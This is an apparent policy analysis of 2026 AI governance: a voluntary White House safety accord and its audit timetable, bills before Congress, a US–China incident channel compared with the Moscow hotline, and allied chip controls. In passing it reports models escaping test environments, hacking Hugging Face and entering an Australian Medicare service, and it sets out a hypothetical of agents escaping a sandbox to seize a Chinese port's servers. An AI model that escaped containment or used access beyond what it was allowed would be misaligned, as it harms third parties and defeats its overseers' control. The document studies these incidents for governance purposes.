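- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. It should also ensure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team.** Its members check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes the problems they find.
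- **An external auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent of the company assesses whether the controls are working.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure that the company fixes the problems.

Banks organise their risk control in much the same way. The clause about hacking is more specific to AI, and it came after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments. Monitoring during training also covers models that a lab never releases.

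Deutscher notes that the leading labs already had several of these practices and that they had not always worked. The OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face got around a mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, safety staff and auditors can take concerns that executives ignore to a board committee, but this helps only if the directors are willing to overrule the executives.

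### What the accord leaves open

The accord names no auditors, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out. Each company can therefore choose its own, and an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they check a company's accounts against rules the company did not write. Frontier AI has no comparable official rulebook. The startup AIUC published a framework for AI safety audits in 2025, with input from several AI companies, but the accord does not require anyone to use it.

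The four layers also do not define how much risk is too much. A company has to fix the problems its auditors identify, but it can continue training and releasing models while it does so. The accord is weaker in this respect than the Seoul commitments of 2024, which included a promise to hold back a model that was too dangerous.

The accord sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found that the government had announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, although his accord asks for outside auditors to do something close to that. He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who misuse AI, but did not mention the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is probably the agency best placed to act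 on a broken promise. The FTC can bring cases against companies that deceive consumers, and has done so when companies broke their own privacy policies. It would struggle to disprove a company's claim to have "robust internal controls", but could disprove a false claim to have hired an outside auditor without much difficulty.

Private lawsuits are a more immediate threat. A class action in California alleges that OpenAI broke a state computer-crime law in the Hugging Face attack, and that the company cannot excuse itself by saying that its models acted on their own. Anthropic warned investors in its stock market prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only robust liability, regulation and a change in the race can reduce the harm. Liability gives every lab a reason to be careful, whether or not it has signed an agreement.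 But courts mostly act after the damage is done, and a company cannot fully pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

### The commitments of 2023

The Biden administration had obtained similar promises in July 2023 from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies agreed to have insiders and outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities before release, to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. They also promised to report publicly on what their models could and could not do, to develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and to invite outsiders to report flaws.

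The 2023 list covers more subjects than the accord. For example, none of the accord's four layers deals specifically with stolen weights. The 2023 promises also included reports to the public, while the accord's auditors report to the company's board. The accord is better on who checks the company's work. In 2023 outside experts were to test a model before its release, whereas the accord's auditor examines the company's controls, and named parts of the company have to respond.

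The companies said in 2023 that their promises would last until regulation covered substantially the same ground, but federal regulation never did. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Promises that a president obtains by executive action can lose government backing after the next election, even if the companies keep them.

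### What has happened since September

Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force in the week after the signing. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. His vice-chairs are Emil Michael, an under-secretary of defence; Scott Kupor; and Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's sceptical chairman.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Counted from that day, the period ends on 12 February 2027. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. Michael is to build a system for labs to warn the government early about hacks, breaches and other problems.

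The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports, inadequate fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". They did not discuss any new laws or rules at the October meeting, so a company could reasonably wonder how they would respond if it ignored the warning.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable agreed with the six companies. It appears in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

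| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance |

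Outsiders can now check some of the promises, such as whether a company has an auditor on 1 January. But the timetable leaves large gaps. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that companies "will aim" to meet the commitments, that nobody has defined the "critical areas" their controls should monitor, and that auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors are also due a month before the internal standards, which the companies will write themselves.

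The order of events could still give a government some evidence about whether self-policing works. If the companies keep to the timetable, the task force will know before its 120 days are over which companies have hired an auditor and which boards have met. It will have hardly any evidence about whether the controls stop a model from misbehaving.

### A start, or enough

David Sacks treated the accord as a success in itself, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). On this view, the accord is better than waiting for an international agreement because six companies can improve their controls now, while an agreement with China might take years or never come. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*,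 likewise describes Vice-President Vance as preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Amodei signed the accord but told reporters that it was only "a start". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who has not campaigned for a slowdown, also called it "a start". The accord's text gives this view some support, since it states that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense.

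Sacks has a point about speed, since the accord went from signature to a timetable in nine weeks, while the Council of Europe's convention still lacks four ratifications two years after it opened for signature. That speed is a reason to have the accord, but not a reason to do nothing more. Better internal controls would make an accident less likely at each company that adopts them, but they would not change how fast the companies race or affect a lab in China. The December timetable fits Amodei's view a little better because it added to the September text, though every addition so far has been voluntary.

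In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a halfway option, a US-led AI standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by mid-September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the industry, but only because federal law obliges most brokers to belong to it and a government agency oversees it. Without such a law, an AI body would be another voluntary arrangement, so this kind of self-regulation would also need legislation from Congress.

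### The proposals before Congress

Congress was at an impasse when the companies signed. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI obsolete, and he called consensus "elusive". Duball reports that Trump opposes federal legislation. Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

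The strictest approach is Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban the most advanced AI, which Congress has not adopted. Under a ban, the labs would not have to trust one another, and there would be little room for lenient auditors. But lawmakers would first have to define the most advanced AI, and a definition based on training compute would soon be out of date. If only the US imposed a ban and Chinese developers carried on, the US would also lose its entire lead in three to seven months. The proposal therefore makes most sense as one half of an agreement with China, or for someone who thinks superintelligence is so dangerous that it hardly matters who builds it.

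Other bills would let development continue under government supervision. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems. Developers could not release such a system without taking part, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. Unlike the accord, the bill has an official evaluator, a condition for release and a fine, as an ordinary safety law would. It also has not passed.

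Anthropic had been confidentially circulating its own draft bill in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called it weaker than the main safety bill already before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws.

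The objection about licences is strong, because without them a lab could pick a lenient evaluator, much as it can under the accord. The court requirement is harder to judge. It puts the burden of proof on a government that knows less about the model than the company does, and by the time a danger is provably imminent it may be too late to act. But a government that can block models at will can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes. The Trump administration had imposed an embargo on Anthropic a few months earlier, which may explain why the company wants a judge involved. A court could still work quickly if the law required evidence that a risk is serious, but not that it is imminent.

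Overriding state laws would matter because the existing binding rules are state laws. Since January 2026, California has required the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Companies dislike following different rules in different states, and a single federal standard would be simpler, but a weak one that replaced stronger state laws would reduce existing protections. Anthropic, whose draft remains a company proposal, conceded that its wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

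On 30 November, about six weeks after the leak, Amodei published an "early outline" of frontier AI legislation with five principles. Three of them have some counterpart in the accord:

| Amodei's principle | Closest part of the accord |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment requirements | Internal controls that monitor dangerous capabilities |
| Testing and auditing | The external auditor |
| Embedded evaluators | The external auditor or evaluator, a looser arrangement |
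| Speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement | None |
| Pacing the frontier | None |

Amodei writes that the accord "advocated similar steps" to the embedded evaluators he proposes. This overstates the similarity, since an auditor who visits once a year could satisfy the accord but would hardly count as embedded.

The last two principles, speed limits and pacing, would change American policy most. The speed limits include his waiting period of 60 to 90 days before new models are used in AI research, while pacing concerns capabilities as a whole. If the limits were law, no lab would fall behind an American rival by obeying them. Anthropic has taken first steps towards following the principles voluntarily. But the principles are still an outline, and it is not yet clear how a regulator would measure how fast frontier capabilities are advancing.

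Congress has not enacted the proposals in the Executive Office of the President's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The June executive order is in force and invites developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure early access to their models. The order sets a 30-day period, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). In September a coalition of organisations asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that members of Congress need to see the framework to write guardrails into law.

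### Why domestic rules matter abroad

To promise China that it will restrain American labs, the US government has to be able to restrain them. At present it could promise very little, because a company can leave the accord without breaking any law. A future president could also drop the accord, as Trump dropped Biden's order.

Climate policy shows the difference that domestic backing makes. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate agreement that set no limits for developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration still signed the Kyoto Protocol the following year but never submitted it to the Senate, so the United States was never bound by it. By contrast, Congress passed a law in 2020 to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, potent greenhouse gases used in refrigeration, before the Senate approved the matching international agreement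 in 2022. American companies already had to comply with the domestic law, so ratification added little to their obligations.

A law on AI could also persuade China because it would give Chinese leaders evidence of American intentions that the accord cannot. In an assurance game, signing an accord without penalties proves little, since a government that secretly planned to race would happily do the same. It would be much less willing to pass a law that made its own labs wait 60 days before using each new model for research. Trump does not seem to have meant the accord as a signal to China, since he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety as he announced it, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

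But a domestic limit could also convince a rival that it need not do anything. If Chinese leaders believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma, an American speed limit gives them the outcome they most want, racing while the other side holds back. They would also have less reason to negotiate, because the United States would already have given them what they wanted. The Senate made a similar complaint about the Kyoto Protocol, which would have limited American emissions but not China's.

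Congress could reduce this risk by making the limits conditional. A law might impose a short waiting period immediately and a longer one only if other countries adopted comparable rules, or let the limits lapse if a rival came too close to catching up. That would leave the United States something to bargain with, but it would require reliable information about what the rival was doing. Requirements to assess risks, admit auditors and report incidents are easier to justify without reciprocity, because they protect Americans from accidents at US companies whatever China does.

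Incident reporting is also directly useful in diplomacy. The US government can warn China about a dangerous incident at an American lab only if it knows about the incident, so the new channel between the two governments depends partly on the reporting system that Michael is to build.

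## Talks and an incident channel between the United States and China

Governments that refuse to limit their own labs can still agree to warn each other when something goes wrong. The United States and China did so in September 2026, and set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Neither government had to slow down a lab, pass a law or admit an inspector, but a warning at the right moment could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack.

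### From Geneva to Beijing

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans raised the misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about US technology restrictions. The two governments held no second round of talks while Biden was president.

The two leaders got further when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The commitment is political, and outsiders cannot check it. It was also easy to make, since neither government was known to want a machine that could launch missiles on its own. It covers only the decision itself. Software may still sort the warnings of an incoming attack or recommend a response, and a president with a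 few minutes to decide might depend heavily on it.

Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 did more for trade than for AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) presented the results as a success for American workers, farmers and industry, but the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals. Both governments said they wanted a "constructive" relationship of strategic stability. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts, concluded that they meant different things by it, and called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". Fudan University was more hopeful, writing that the visit had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue.

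News of planned AI talks came on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked other companies. Three days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said China would work with the United States to carry out what the two leaders had agreed on AI, according to The Beijing News' *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted to talk because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand.

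### New York and Washington in September

Trade officials then took over the subject. On 20 September China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in one sentence at the end of a report on economic talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the discussion the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, which was in its eighth round.

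He and Bessent meet regularly and have their presidents' attention, which the Geneva delegations lacked. But neither man is responsible for cyber defence or for supervising labs, and a quarrel over tariffs could now interrupt the AI talks as well. The two presidents extended their trade truce by only two months that week.

The day after the New York talks, Bessent said the two sides had agreed to open a hotline or "incident line" for AI safety incidents (Phoenix TV, *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题*, 2026). Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) adds that the two sides wanted a common understanding of the main risks, including runaway agents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that count as threats to national security.

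Xi then paid a state visit to Washington. The White House published the results late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese government published its version on Saturday. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost identical apart from a few words:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super Intelligence (SI) | AI |
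| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Subject of the dialogue | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

An October meeting would have satisfied "by November" but not "in November." The difference matters mainly because neither text gives a specific day.

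The names may cause more trouble. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's statement that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese government kept writing "AI". Nobody has yet built superintelligence, so an official who read "SI incident" literally could conclude that the channel does not cover anything that has happened so far.

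### Whether the dialogue met in November

In a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi's upcoming meeting at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as reported in ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement had not mentioned testing or human judgment.

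A week later the governments had still not announced a separate date for the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met on the afternoon of 19 November. The official Chinese account, by 杨 and 王 (2026), in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. In its one sentence from Xi on AI, he calls on both countries to communicate more, guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. In its summary of Trump's remarks, he lists farm products, energy and "super intelligence" as areas for cooperation.

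On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("The China–US AI dialogue: what to discuss next") still described the next round as scheduled for November. No public statement confirms that officials held a separate round before the month ended.

Both governments met their deadline if the presidents' conversation counts as the exchange, but probably missed it if the September texts meant a working meeting of officials. The conversation produced Xi's sentence on human control and, by Bessent's account, an understanding on military decisions. The presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for strategic stability, which could in principle include AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

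### From an incident to a response

An incident channel is useful only if several people do their jobs in the right order, and the US and Chinese governments have published very little about any of these jobs.

Someone has to detect an incident before the channel can be used, usually the lab whose model misbehaved or the victim. The US government is still building an early-warning system for American labs. In China, several agencies share responsibility for AI, and nobody has said which one would collect reports for the channel.

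A government then has to decide whether the incident is worth reporting. Bessent has described the channel as a way for either side to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its own models, but he has not said what counts as serious. It is also unclear which models count as a country's own, because many Chinese models are open-weight. If criminals in a third country use one to attack an American hospital, Beijing could reasonably reply that it knows nothing about the attack.

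Governments also have reasons to keep quiet about accidents. Suppose that admitting an accident does a government harm c through embarrassment, and that it suffers harm h if the other side discovers the accident unannounced and perhaps takes it for an attack. If d is the chance of discovery, the government gains from reporting when d × h is greater than c. If h is five times c, it should report any accident with more than a 20% chance of being discovered. An accident in which a model breaks into a foreign network will often meet that threshold, but one in which a model deceives its developers inside a closed laboratory probably won't, although other labs could learn a great deal from it. Governments acting only from self-interest would therefore use the channel to report accidents that cross borders, but would leave out many early signs of losing control.

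For the other side to act, the message needs to include which system is involved, what it has done, which network addresses it is using and whether anyone has stopped it. Some of this is sensitive. A reader could use a full account of how an agent broke into one server to break into similar ones.

The recipient must be able to confirm that a message comes from the other government. AI can imitate voices, so a familiar official's voice on the telephone is no longer good evidence. Secret codes exchanged in advance would work, if both sides tested them regularly. Neither government has said publicly how it will authenticate messages.

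Finally, the recipient of an alert has to respond. It might only acknowledge the message, or it might help contain the incident, ask questions and hold back its own countermeasures while it waits for answers. According to EconoTimes, public statements do not specify who would staff the line or what either side should do after an alert. The article also summarises Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one country could misread a technical event as an attack because the two lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond.

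### A hypothetical case

Suppose that AI agents at a lab in San Francisco escape from a test environment at two in the morning and break into the servers of a container port in Ningbo to get more computing power. The port's cranes stop, and Chinese engineers know only that the intrusion came from American addresses.

Four hours later the lab notices strange traffic and shuts down the agents it can find. It alerts Washington, where officials have to decide whether a stopped port in China is a serious incident. Under the original American proposal, they would ask whether it threatened national security, and might disagree about whether that meant American or Chinese security. If the lawyers take a day to decide, China will have gone 28 hours without an explanation for an attack from the United States on one of its largest ports.

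If the officials decide at once, their message will reach Beijing at ten at night. A duty officer would see it within minutes, but a trade official might not see it until the next morning.

China then has to decide whether to believe the message, since a country that had attacked the port on purpose might also call it an accident. Suppose Chinese analysts start with a 20% chance that the intrusion is accidental. They think the Americans would send a warning after 80% of real accidents and a false one after 20% of deliberate attacks. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, raises the chance of an accident to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.16), or 50%. That is a large increase, but hardly enough to reassure a general. If the message includes addresses and logs that an attacker would be reluctant to reveal, and analysts put the chance of such a message after an attack at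 only 5%, the probability rises to 80%. A technical report would therefore be much more reassuring than a bare apology, and the two governments would benefit from agreeing on what a message should contain before they need to send one.

The Chinese engineers use the addresses to block the agents, and they find a copy that the lab did not know about. They can tell the lab only if the channel works in both directions and someone in Washington is still staffing it.

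The case is invented but plausible. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during what the company described as an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack, but China would have had ample reason to suspect one if the model had entered a Chinese system.

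### The Moscow line

People often compare the AI channel to the line that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American officials had needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages. The two governments signed an agreement in June 1963, and the line was working by the end of August. The line, nicknamed the red telephone, was a pair of teleprinters. Written messages gave each side time to translate and think. Operators at both ends tested the equipment every hour.

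The line proved useful in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when the two leaders exchanged about twenty messages. After Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, what the aircraft were doing, so that Moscow would not think the United States was joining the war. An AI incident channel would have much the same purpose.

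Either side can still lie over a hotline. When Jimmy Carter used the hotline in 1979 to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for Soviet troops, which Carter thought was a lie.

Washington and Moscow later agreed on what to report. In 1971, each promised to tell the other immediately about any accident that could detonate one of its nuclear weapons. From 1988 they ran centres, staffed day and night, to exchange routine notices about missiles and inspections. This kind of contact has survived very bad relations. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would keep sending notices of missile launches under a separate agreement.

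The Chernobyl accident of 1986 shows that a government may delay reporting an accident that affects other countries. The Soviet government announced it two days later, only after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Within five months, states had adopted a convention that requires notice of accidents whose radiation could cross a border and affect another country's safety. A similar threshold would suit AI quite well, because it depends on the effects abroad and not on how advanced the technology is. But it would leave out the accidents inside laboratories that governments are most tempted to hide.

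### Calls that China did not take

The United States and China have had a direct phone line between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008, but these lines have worked poorly in crises. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, Jiang Zemin refused to take Bill Clinton's calls for about a week. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft, which made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan, and American diplomats spent hours trying to reach someone in Beijing who would talk to them. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, the White House coordinator for Asia, complained that such lines had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023 the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a call just after an American jet had shot down a Chinese balloon, and China declined.

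The equipment worked, but in some cases Chinese officials may have needed time to agree on a position before anyone was allowed to speak. They also used silence to show anger. Chinese strategists have argued that crisis lines, like seat belts for reckless drivers, make it safer for American forces to operate close to China.

An AI channel avoids some of this. The United States could not call off a runaway agent as it could a patrol, and the agent could just as easily come from a Chinese lab, so both governments have reason to want warnings. But to Beijing, the Ningbo case would look a lot like Belgrade, because Americans would again have done serious damage and said it was a mistake. If only senior politicians can answer the line, they may again prefer not to. The Russian missile notices suggest that technicians who exchange routine messages every week would be more likely to answer.

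The two militaries are also working on their own communications. In September the governments agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between them, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told ABC News that such working-level contacts could make stability last longer than the leaders' personal diplomacy could. It is not clear how the military communications and the AI channel would work together if an AI system damaged a military network.

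### What Trump and Xi said about military decisions

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that both presidents had agreed there that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne reported his remarks in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

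This would go much further than the Lima statement, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker. Both governments published the Lima commitment, whereas the evidence for the Shenzhen understanding is Bessent's oral account. The Chinese readout does not mention military decisions. Xi's sentence about human control is consistent with Bessent's account, but it could equally have been about chatbots. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

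The wording is also vague. Bessent referred to "any" military decision and, in the same sentence, to "major" actions. A missile strike on a city is clearly major, but a swarm of drones defending a ship or a cyberattack that spreads further than the attackers intended may not be. "Involved" is just as vague. It could mean that an officer examines each target, approves a list of a hundred targets in a minute, or switches the system on in the morning.

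Verification would be very hard, because a weapon that waits for a human order looks the same from outside as one that doesn't, and a software change can alter its behaviour overnight. In the same week, American diplomats in Geneva were opposing binding rules on autonomous weapons, so the US government evidently wanted to avoid committing itself.

The understanding may still be useful, because Chinese commanders who believe that a person must approve any major American operation have less reason to treat a machine's odd movement as the start of a war. They would be more likely to believe this if both presidents signed the same text.

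### The Chinese view

Chinese officials have been consistently willing to talk. In Washington in September, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), a Japanese-language report on a press conference by the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun on 28 September, says that he first called for a fair global system of AI governance with the UN in the central role, then said that China was also ready to keep talking with the United States.

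Beijing dislikes American attempts to organise other countries without China. Asked about a new US-led declaration on AI on 16 November, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed circles in the field, according to Jiemian's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, was gentler at the dinner where Bessent gave his speech. He used a well-known Chinese phrase about a bright future and a winding road, according to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026).

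The most specific Chinese text comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China–US AI dialogue will discuss") cites a person involved in the Chinese negotiations, who explained that time had been short in September and that the two countries planned to take up concrete problems in November. The article proposes three subjects for the talks:

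- a shared classification of AI risks, so that both sides mean the same thing by a major risk or a serious loss of control
- rules for the incident channel, covering which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that does not comply
- a wider framework in which China takes a full part and more countries have a voice

These rules are stricter than anything Washington has published, and they would close most of the gaps in the channel. Yuyuan Tantian argues that without reports there will be no record of cases from which to learn how the risks develop. The article is commentary, not an official position, but an account with these connections is unlikely to contradict the government on such a subject. The article is also hopeful, and quotes a California state senator, Jerry McNerney, who thinks his state could build trust with China while the federal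 government moves slowly.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, proposes that the talks move beyond incidents to what developers must do before they release a system. Testing is also on Bessent's list, so this would be a natural next subject, although officials can compare testing methods for years without making any test compulsory.

Chinese suspicion persists. When Amodei called for pacing in September, the Chinese leadership and state-backed media dismissed his warnings as fearmongering meant to give the United States an advantage. Trump called such fears a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Both governments softened their language within weeks, but each had shown that it could see a proposal to slow down as a trick by the other.

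### Whether to expect more

The main reason to expect more is self-interest. Neither country wants a runaway AI agent in its ports or a war over a misunderstanding, and neither would fall behind in the AI race by setting up a warning line. The presidents have met three times in 2026 and plan a fourth meeting, which gives officials regular deadlines. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that the two countries could begin by sharing technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. If each country would hold back provided it trusted the other to do the same, as in an assurance game, a record of honest warnings would also make restraint a little more likely.

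American officials have been clear about the limits of the talks. Bessent said in his November speech that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide", and ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump refused to work with China on AI safety only four days after the Washington summit, and the United States tightened its chip controls three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen.

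China wants the talks to lead to a larger role for the UN and an end to exclusive groups, which is almost the opposite of what the United States wants. The two governments can run a hotline despite this disagreement, but it would make a limit on AI development very hard to negotiate.

Disputes over other issues could end the talks. China suspended several military dialogues in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. In Shenzhen, Xi again warned Trump about Taiwan, a few sentences before he discussed AI.

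A working channel within a year seems fairly likely, because both governments have publicly promised one and it would require little of them. A limit on AI development seems less likely, since the US government has ruled out even moving gradually toward one. The first sign of a working channel would be the two governments naming the offices at each end and exchanging test messages. They could do both without agreeing on anything else, including what to call AI.

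## Groups of allies, chip export controls and rival institutions

Four days before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, the United States and nine other governments agreed to protect the supply chains behind AI. The next day the United States tightened its chip export controls. Both steps tie some states more closely together at the expense of others, mainly China. Supporters think such measures preserve an American lead that could allow the United States to proceed more cautiously. Critics think they leave China with little to gain from cooperating.

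### The agreement behind the press reports

The official text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, has ten signatories. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which follows the State Department's press release, lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Early press reports mentioned nine governments, a number that EconoTimes took from the Financial Times. The difference is Singapore, which is missing from the Financial Times list relayed by InternetUA's *9 країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026).

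All ten belong to Pax Silica, the US-led group that began with a non-binding declaration in December 2025. Since its second summit in June 2026, the group has had 24 member countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. They range from Japan and Germany to Costa Rica and Kazakhstan, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Canada and Mexico are not members.

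Members of Pax Silica contribute different parts of the AI supply chain. Jacob Helberg, the US under-secretary of state in charge of the initiative, points out that the knowledge needed to design a chip, the machine that makes it and the port that ships it may be in different countries. In return, members hope for access to the parts they lack. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, they promise to try to give trusted partners access to "the full stack" of AI technology, and to cooperate in protecting sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control".

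The November declaration adds a shared description of what needs protection: technologies whose theft or transfer could give a hostile power a military or economic advantage, and infrastructure such as ports, power grids and data networks. The signatories proposed five working groups, including one on "SI security and resilience".

Neither declaration names China or sets a penalty for outsiders. Guancha's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) notes that the signatories have no common list of controlled technologies and no binding system of export restrictions against China. Each member's own laws therefore determine what an outsider loses.

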